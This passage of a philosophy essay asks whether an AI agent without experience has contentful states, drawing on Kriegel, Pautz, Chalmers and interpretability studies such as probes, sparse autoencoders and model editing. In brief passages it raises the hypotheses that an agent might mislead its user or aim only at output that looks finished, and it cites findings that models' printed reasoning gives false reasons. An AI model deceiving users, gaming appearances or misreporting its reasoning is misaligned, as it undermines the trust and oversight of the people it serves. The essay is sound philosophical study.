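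A related argument concerns *zombies*, imaginary creatures that function exactly as human beings do but have no experience. Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, argues that a zombie may have a state that works just like the thought that it is raining without having that thought. A zombie winces and cries out when it burns its hand, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is in pain, and Lennon thinks we should treat thought the same way. One reason is that a person could have the experience of thinking that it isn't raining while saying that it is and reaching for an umbrella. This person seems irrational, but a philosopher who identifies thoughts by what they do must say that the person thinks it is raining and isn't irrational.

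This is a good argument that experience can matter when it conflicts with behaviour, but it doesn't show that states have no content in an agent assumed to have no experience. Lennon also distinguishes thoughts, which are conscious, from unconscious states that share their contents. In one experiment, people who spent a few minutes on anagrams before choosing a roommate tended to choose better than people who spent the time deliberating. Lennon says that the unconscious states behind such a choice have content because of the conscious judgements they lead to. The agent has no conscious thoughts, and its change of plan leads to no conscious judgement of its own, so on this view its states have no content.

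Pautz, like Kriegel, uses interpretation, but he starts from the sensory experience of the person being interpreted. When the bookkeeper looks at the list of files, her visual experience gives her a reason to believe that the March file is missing. The agent receives the same list as text, but it has no experience that could give it a reason. Pautz's theory also treats a person's actions as the things she experiences herself as making happen, so the agent's search isn't an action in this sense.

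Pautz thinks that a person who understands and accepts a sentence can believe what it means in her community. To give the agent beliefs in this way, he would have to explain what understanding and accepting a sentence could be in a system with no experiences. He could easily allow the agent only very indeterminate content. Its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it believes the file is missing and wants to finish the report. Its behaviour also fits the hypothesis that it believes the file is still in the folder, wants to avoid opening it, and is trying to mislead the bookkeeper. The agent has no experiences that would make either set of beliefs more reasonable than the other.

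### Why Kriegel's account can give a different answer

On Kriegel's account, the agent's state has the content "the March file is missing" if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe that content to it. The agent doesn't need to have any conscious states, although the interpreter's thought must be conscious.

| Account | Whose experience matters | Premise that decides the case | Does the agent's state have content? |
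|---|---|---|---|
| Potentialism | The agent's own, even if only potential | The state could not become conscious | No |
| Inferentialism | The agent's own | The agent has no conscious states to which the state could be linked | No |
| Eliminativism about all states without experience | The state's own | A state without experience has no content | No |
| Pautz's theory | The agent's own sensory experience | No experience gives the agent reasons for belief | No determinate content |
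| Kriegel's interpretivism | A possible interpreter's | An ideal interpreter would ascribe a content to the state | Yes, if the premise is true |

The difference between the last two rows shows that interpretation alone doesn't determine whether the agent's state has determinate content. Pautz and Kriegel could imagine the same ideal interpreter, with the same evidence and standards, and still disagree about the agent, because Pautz requires the interpreter to begin from the experiences of whatever it is interpreting. If Kriegel added that requirement, his account would also deny that the agent's state has determinate content.

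The agent is an easier case for Kriegel than the potter on the planet without experience. His verdict on the potter depends on whether the interpreter has to exist or only has to be possible. The agent shares a world with conscious people who can interpret it, so Kriegel can ascribe content to its state on either view.

These verdicts are inferences from theories that philosophers developed mainly to explain human minds. McGinn came close to stating one in a 1988 passage that Kriegel quotes. He describes, with some sympathy, a view on which all content originally belongs to conscious states and the contents we attribute to machines are "dependent or metaphorical or instrumental". These words suggest different verdicts. If the content is dependent, the agent's state could really be about the file, as the word "cat" is really about cats. If it is only metaphorical, the state is about the file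 only in the way that a cloud is angry. Kriegel's interpretivism supports the first reading, because he thinks an ideal interpreter's ascriptions are literally true.

Kriegel discusses McGinn's passage using the example of a passenger who says that she is flying to the capital of Georgia as she boards a plane to Atlanta. We are justified in interpreting her as unconsciously believing that Atlanta is the capital, because this explains what she has done and helps us predict what she will do. If it did neither, Kriegel says, we would not be justified in ascribing the belief to her. The same reasoning seems to apply to the agent. If its state represents the March file as missing, we can understand why it searched the drive, stopped looking for the total and turned to the nightly sheets.

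An engineer could object that the agent's computations already explain all this. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict an AI system's behaviour better than explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. But he thinks that they can be too complicated for people to follow, that they leave out why the system acted, and that they may miss generalizations. The last point already applied to the nurse and her neurons. If a second agent with entirely different weights also searched the drive and added up the nightly sheets, "it represented the file as missing" would explain what both agents did.

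### Weights, running systems and characters

The interpreter still has to work out which thing has the state. The same model can run in many offices at once, so one copy may print that the March file is missing while another reads a March file elsewhere. Both copies use the same weights, which training fixed before the bookkeeper gave the agent its task. So the weights can't contain the information that *her* file is missing.

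A model's weights may contain general information, for instance that a month's sales are the sum of each night's sales. Chalmers compares what a network encodes in its weights to beliefs that a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and what it encodes in its activations to active judgements. On this comparison, an interpreter could ascribe lasting beliefs about arithmetic and geography to the weights, and a judgement about the March file to one run of the model.

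The comparison with people isn't exact. The bookkeeper's belief that the file is missing will last overnight because something in her brain has changed. The agent's weights haven't changed, but its text now includes the list of files and the sentence about the missing one. If the bookkeeper saves this text, switches off the computer and loads the text on another machine the next morning, the agent can carry on. The saved text does roughly what Otto's notebook does for him. It therefore seems best to ascribe the state to the model together with its text, and to treat the second machine as continuing the same run.

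A model can also write as a character. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to play a forgetful stage manager in a game with her daughter. The agent has already listed the contents of the drive, so its text shows that the script is in a folder called "Old". As the stage manager, it prints "I haven't the faintest idea where I put it" and suggests five wrong folders before the right one.

If the agent were guessing at random and never repeated a guess, it would leave the right folder until last in one game out of six. The chance of it doing this four games in a row would be 1 in 1,296. If it does, the better explanation is that it keeps choosing the wrong folders because some state of the agent represents where the script is. The interpreter should therefore ascribe to the running system the information that the script is in "Old", and ascribe ignorance only to the stage manager, as readers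 do with a character in a novel. When the agent is doing the accounts, the character it plays and the running system usually agree, so they are easy to confuse.

This example also shows why the interpreter can't simply assume that the agent's sentences are true. Many language models print intermediate steps before they answer, and these often look like a record of their reasoning. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues which found that such steps often give false reasons for the model's answer. The steps also leave out a great deal. The agent might print that it is adding up the nightly sheets because the March file is missing, although it would have added them up anyway. The interpreter could check this by asking what the agent would have done if the file had been there.

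### Looking inside

Philosophers differ on how much evidence the interpreter should have. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour and surroundings, whereas Lewis's has all the physical facts about her. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system. These include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. Kriegel's interpreter has all of this evidence too.

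Lewis said that interpreting a person from all the physical facts was not a real-life task, because nobody could know so much about a human brain. With an AI system, researchers can often record almost everything it computes. If the system has no experiences, they also aren't missing any facts about experience that the ideal interpreter would know. Their main difficulty is working out what the system represents from billions of numbers.

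Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal for this work. A thought-logging system would use the computational facts about an AI system to list the AI's judgements, goals and degrees of confidence as they change over time. For the bookkeeper's agent, the log might begin with the goal of reporting March's sales, then add a judgement, with a probability of 0.95, that the March file is missing, and a new goal of adding up the nightly sheets. Chalmers wrote in early 2025 that no broad and reliable method of thought logging yet existed, and he expected the project to take decades.

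He distinguishes two kinds of evidence that most theories of content use. One is the *information* a state carries, which depends on the conditions it occurs with. The other is the *use* the system makes of the state, which depends on what the state leads to. If a pattern of activation in the agent appears whenever a file it needs is missing, that is evidence from information. If producing the pattern artificially makes the agent search for a file that isn't missing, that is evidence from use. Neither is conclusive by itself. For example, the processor might also heat up whenever the agent discovers a missing file, but nothing the agent does depends on that heat.

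Researchers have used both kinds of evidence in experiments on simpler cases. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues studied a network that processed descriptions of a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". They trained *probes*, which are small programs, to predict from the network's activations whether a statement about that world was true. According to Chalmers, the probes succeeded in certain areas of the network, which suggests that those areas may represent where the key is. A similar probe for the bookkeeper's agent would be trained to predict from the agent's activations whether a file was in a folder.

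In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. They then trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations, and the probes could distinguish, for example, cases in which there was a black disc on the square e4 from cases in which there wasn't. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white disc on e4 instead, the network made moves that fit a board with a white disc there better than one with a black disc.

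The second step matters because a probe might find a pattern that the network never uses. The change in the network's moves is evidence that the pattern helps guide its play. An ideal interpreter would probably take the pattern to represent a black disc on e4, since this explains both when it occurs and what happens when someone alters it. However, the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for, and they knew the true state of the board. It would be much harder to build a probe for something nobody had thought of, or for a claim whose truth nobody knew. Such probes also don't obviously reveal goals.

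Another method starts without a list of things to look for. A *sparse auto-encoder* is a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. About 100 units were active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although the researchers used Claude itself to interpret them. One unit was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers increased its activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. The unit was sometimes active for other bridges too.

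We can't tell what a system judges just by finding a unit for a concept. The bookkeeper's agent might have active units for "March", "file" and "missing" whether it represents that the March file is missing, that it isn't missing, or that the April file is missing and the March file isn't. Chalmers makes the same point about conceptual interpretability in general, and adds that we also need to know whether a system treats what it represents as true or as a goal. In 2024, Feng and colleagues addressed part of the problem by using one probe to find names in a network's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. They could then recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", instead of just finding that "Greg" and "Italy" were both active.

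Researchers can also try to change what a model represents. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some activations in a middle layer were especially important. When they changed that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

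If a person said these things, we would conclude that she believed the tower was in Rome. But Chalmers reports that the change worked poorly in the other direction. When researchers gave the altered model a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete it with "The Eiffel Tower". A fully informed interpreter would take this failure into account, and might ascribe something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. The state seems to affect what the model says about the Eiffel Tower more than what it says about Rome.

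### Files, words and rival interpretations

Language models first learn to predict text, so an interpreter could suppose that the agent's state represents only which words are likely to come next, and not anything about a file. On this interpretation, the agent prints "The March file is missing" because a competent assistant's text would probably continue that way. Chalmers says it is tricky to determine whether a language model's attitudes concern words or the world, but he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

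The two interpretations, one about files and one about words, are less opposed than they appear. A competent assistant's next words depend on which files exist, so they are hard to predict without keeping track of the files. Similarly, following a chess game helps someone predict the commentator's next sentence. If a single state in the agent changes with the list of files and then affects searches, sums and sentences in several languages, it is simpler to interpret that state as being about the files. If each of these outputs depended on a different state, the interpretation about words would look better.

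Other rivals are harder to exclude. The hypothesis that the agent wants to avoid the file resembles the hypothesis that the zookeeper wants to upset the monkeys, which didn't fit the pleasure she felt when they ate. The agent feels no pleasure or disappointment, but the interpreter can use a record of its training instead. That record may show that the agent became more likely to do the things that completed tasks, which counts against the hypothesis that it is trying to fail. This evidence is limited, because training that rewards finished reports could produce a system that aims at finished reports, or one that aims at whatever looks finished to the person who asked for them.

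The interpreter might also find the agent too unreliable to have any settled view. Suppose it says the March file is missing when the bookkeeper asks directly, but a minute later writes "see the March file" in the report. Chalmers points out that people also make mistakes, and that consistently wrong answers suggest a false belief. He suggests that an AI system whose answers keep changing with the wording of the question may make different judgements at different times. On Kriegel's account, the interpreter could ascribe these brief judgements to the agent's states without ascribing any lasting belief to the agent.

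Finally, two runs can involve exactly the same computations but concern different files. Engineers may test the agent on a copy of the theatre's drive, with the same file missing. Its activations during the test could exactly match those of the agent in the bookkeeper's office. Yet one run seems to concern the theatre's drive and the other the copy. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can take facts about the environment into account, or restrict itself to contents that depend only on the system's internal states. An interpreter using restricted contents could ascribe to both runs the content that the file named "March" is missing from the folder being searched. This content is true in both cases and explains the same behaviour.

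### Whether this is only the content of a sign

Even if all this is right, the agent may have content only in the way that a road sign does. People wrote the text the model learned from and gave the words on the bookkeeper's screen their meanings, and she reads them. Kriegel, explaining Grice's view, says that if the wind drew the letters "cat" in the sand in a world without thinking creatures, they would not mean *cat*. If the agent had no users and nobody had ever spoken English, its printed sentence might also mean nothing.

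But this objection concerns the sentence, and the interpreter is also considering the state that made the agent search the drive. Nobody chose a pattern of activations to stand for a missing file, the way an official chose a leaping deer to stand for a warning. The pattern developed during training, and the engineers may not know it exists. So Grice's account, which relies on what people intend, doesn't seem to give it a meaning. If the pattern has a content, it must be because of its place in the agent's processing.

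Its place there also distinguishes the agent from Block's lookup table, in which every conversation has a separate entry. When Meng and colleagues altered GPT-J's answer about the Eiffel Tower, the model's travel advice changed too. In the Othello network, changing one square on the represented board affected the choice of moves. These results suggest that one state can combine with others to help produce many different outputs. The connections may be patchier than in a person, as the failure of the sentence about Rome shows, so the comparison with minds is a matter of degree.

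This doesn't settle whether the agent *believes* that the file is missing. Chalmers suggests that researchers who want to avoid disputes about AI minds can use "generalized propositional attitudes", which include representations and goals that don't require a mind. He would ascribe these even to a thermostat, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, so disagreement about which systems really have beliefs is partly verbal. On Horgan and Kriegel's proposal about the mark of the mental, the agent's state would have content but not be mental, unless its similarity to human beliefs counted as the right relation to conscious states.

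### Whether the file is missing *to* the agent

When the bookkeeper sees that the file isn't in the folder, her experience presents this *to her*. According to Kriegel, an unconscious state, considered by itself, has the two-place relation "*x* represents *y*", while a conscious state has the three-place relation "*x* represents *y* to *z*". He calls a state *intrinsically subjective* if it has the three-place relation without anyone needing a separate representation of the state. In the agent's case, *x* is the pattern of activation and *y* is the missing file, but nothing seems to be *z*, except perhaps an engineer who studies the pattern.

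Kriegel takes this idea from McGinn, who says that conscious content has two faces. It is directed outward at an object and also present to a subject. Someone who sees a laptop is aware of the laptop and, less explicitly, of seeing it. Her brain might also represent the laptop unconsciously, but that representation would not present the laptop to her. McGinn argues that a state must have both faces to have its intentionality in itself. Since he holds that only conscious states have both, he concludes that only they have their intentionality in themselves.

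One could look for a *z* inside the agent. Millikan's theory of content considers the systems that use a representation as well as those that produce it, so one could say the pattern represents the missing file to the part of the agent that issues search commands. Kriegel doubts that this is the relation he means. He is describing how things are for a whole person, and parts of a system can use a representation without any person being aware of it. Being available for use is also a disposition, whereas being present to someone happens at a particular time.

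An engineer could add a monitor that records an AI agent's internal states and prints "I represent the March file as missing". But the monitor would only add a second representation, about the first, so the first would still not be subjective in itself. On Kriegel's higher-order tracking theory, however, a state is conscious when a higher-order state tracks it in the right way. If the monitor tracked the agent's state in that way, the theory would imply that the agent had an experience, and the example would no longer be of a system without one.

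If intrinsic subjectivity were necessary for any content, the agent's state would not be about the file, nor would the zookeeper's standing belief about bananas be about bananas. Kriegel says that when a person unconsciously believes that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, the traces in her brain represent Atlanta impersonally, like tracks in the snow that nobody has noticed. He uses intrinsic subjectivity to distinguish underived from derived content, and he wants unconscious beliefs to have derived content. So he can't use it to deny derived content to the agent while granting it to unconscious beliefs.

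A more limited objection is that the content isn't the agent's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Ludwig argues that nothing determines whose state an unconscious state is unless it is a disposition to produce a conscious state of the right sort. On this view, the zookeeper's belief about bananas is hers because it disposes her to have conscious thoughts about bananas. The agent's state does not dispose the agent to have any conscious thoughts. The state may dispose the bookkeeper to have a conscious thought when she reads the screen, but that hardly makes it her belief.

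Ludwig's requirement would also make it hard to say why the visual state that turns a woman's wrist is hers, since it may never lead to a conscious state with the right content. We could say that it is hers because it belongs to the processing that guides her hand. By the same standard, the state that represents the March file as missing belongs to the run of the model whose searches it guides, not to the stage manager or to a copy in another office. This kind of ownership is weaker than the bookkeeper's ownership of her conscious thoughts. It identifies which system has the state, but the file's absence still matters only to the bookkeeper.

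### Experience and moral standing

Kriegel's account therefore gives the agent contents without giving it experiences. Inferring experience from content would contradict our assumption that the agent has none, and would also imply that road signs are conscious, since they have content too. Chalmers similarly distinguishes logging a system's thoughts from logging its conscious states. Logging conscious states would be harder because it would require a scientific theory of which physical or computational states produce consciousness. A complete log of what the agent represented could leave open whether it was conscious.

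It also does not follow that the agent has *moral standing*, meaning that its own interests matter morally. The deer sign has content, but taking it down does not wrong it. The agent may seem different because the interpreter might also ascribe goals to it. If the bookkeeper closes the program before it finishes adding up the nightly sheets, she frustrates one of those goals. A philosopher who thinks that frustrating any goal harms the thing that has it might conclude that she has harmed the agent. But that view also implies that opening a window on a cold day harms a thermostat, which has a goal in Chalmers's generalized sense.

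Someone could reply that only sufficiently complex goals matter, or only goals that belong to a system with beliefs. That would be a moral claim, and it does not follow from an account of what makes a state be about a file. The ascription is still useful in practice, because it distinguishes a system that represents a file as missing from one that has the goal of making it go missing. Both may have active states for "file" and "missing", and the bookkeeper has good reason to want to know which one she is using, even if neither has ever had an experience.
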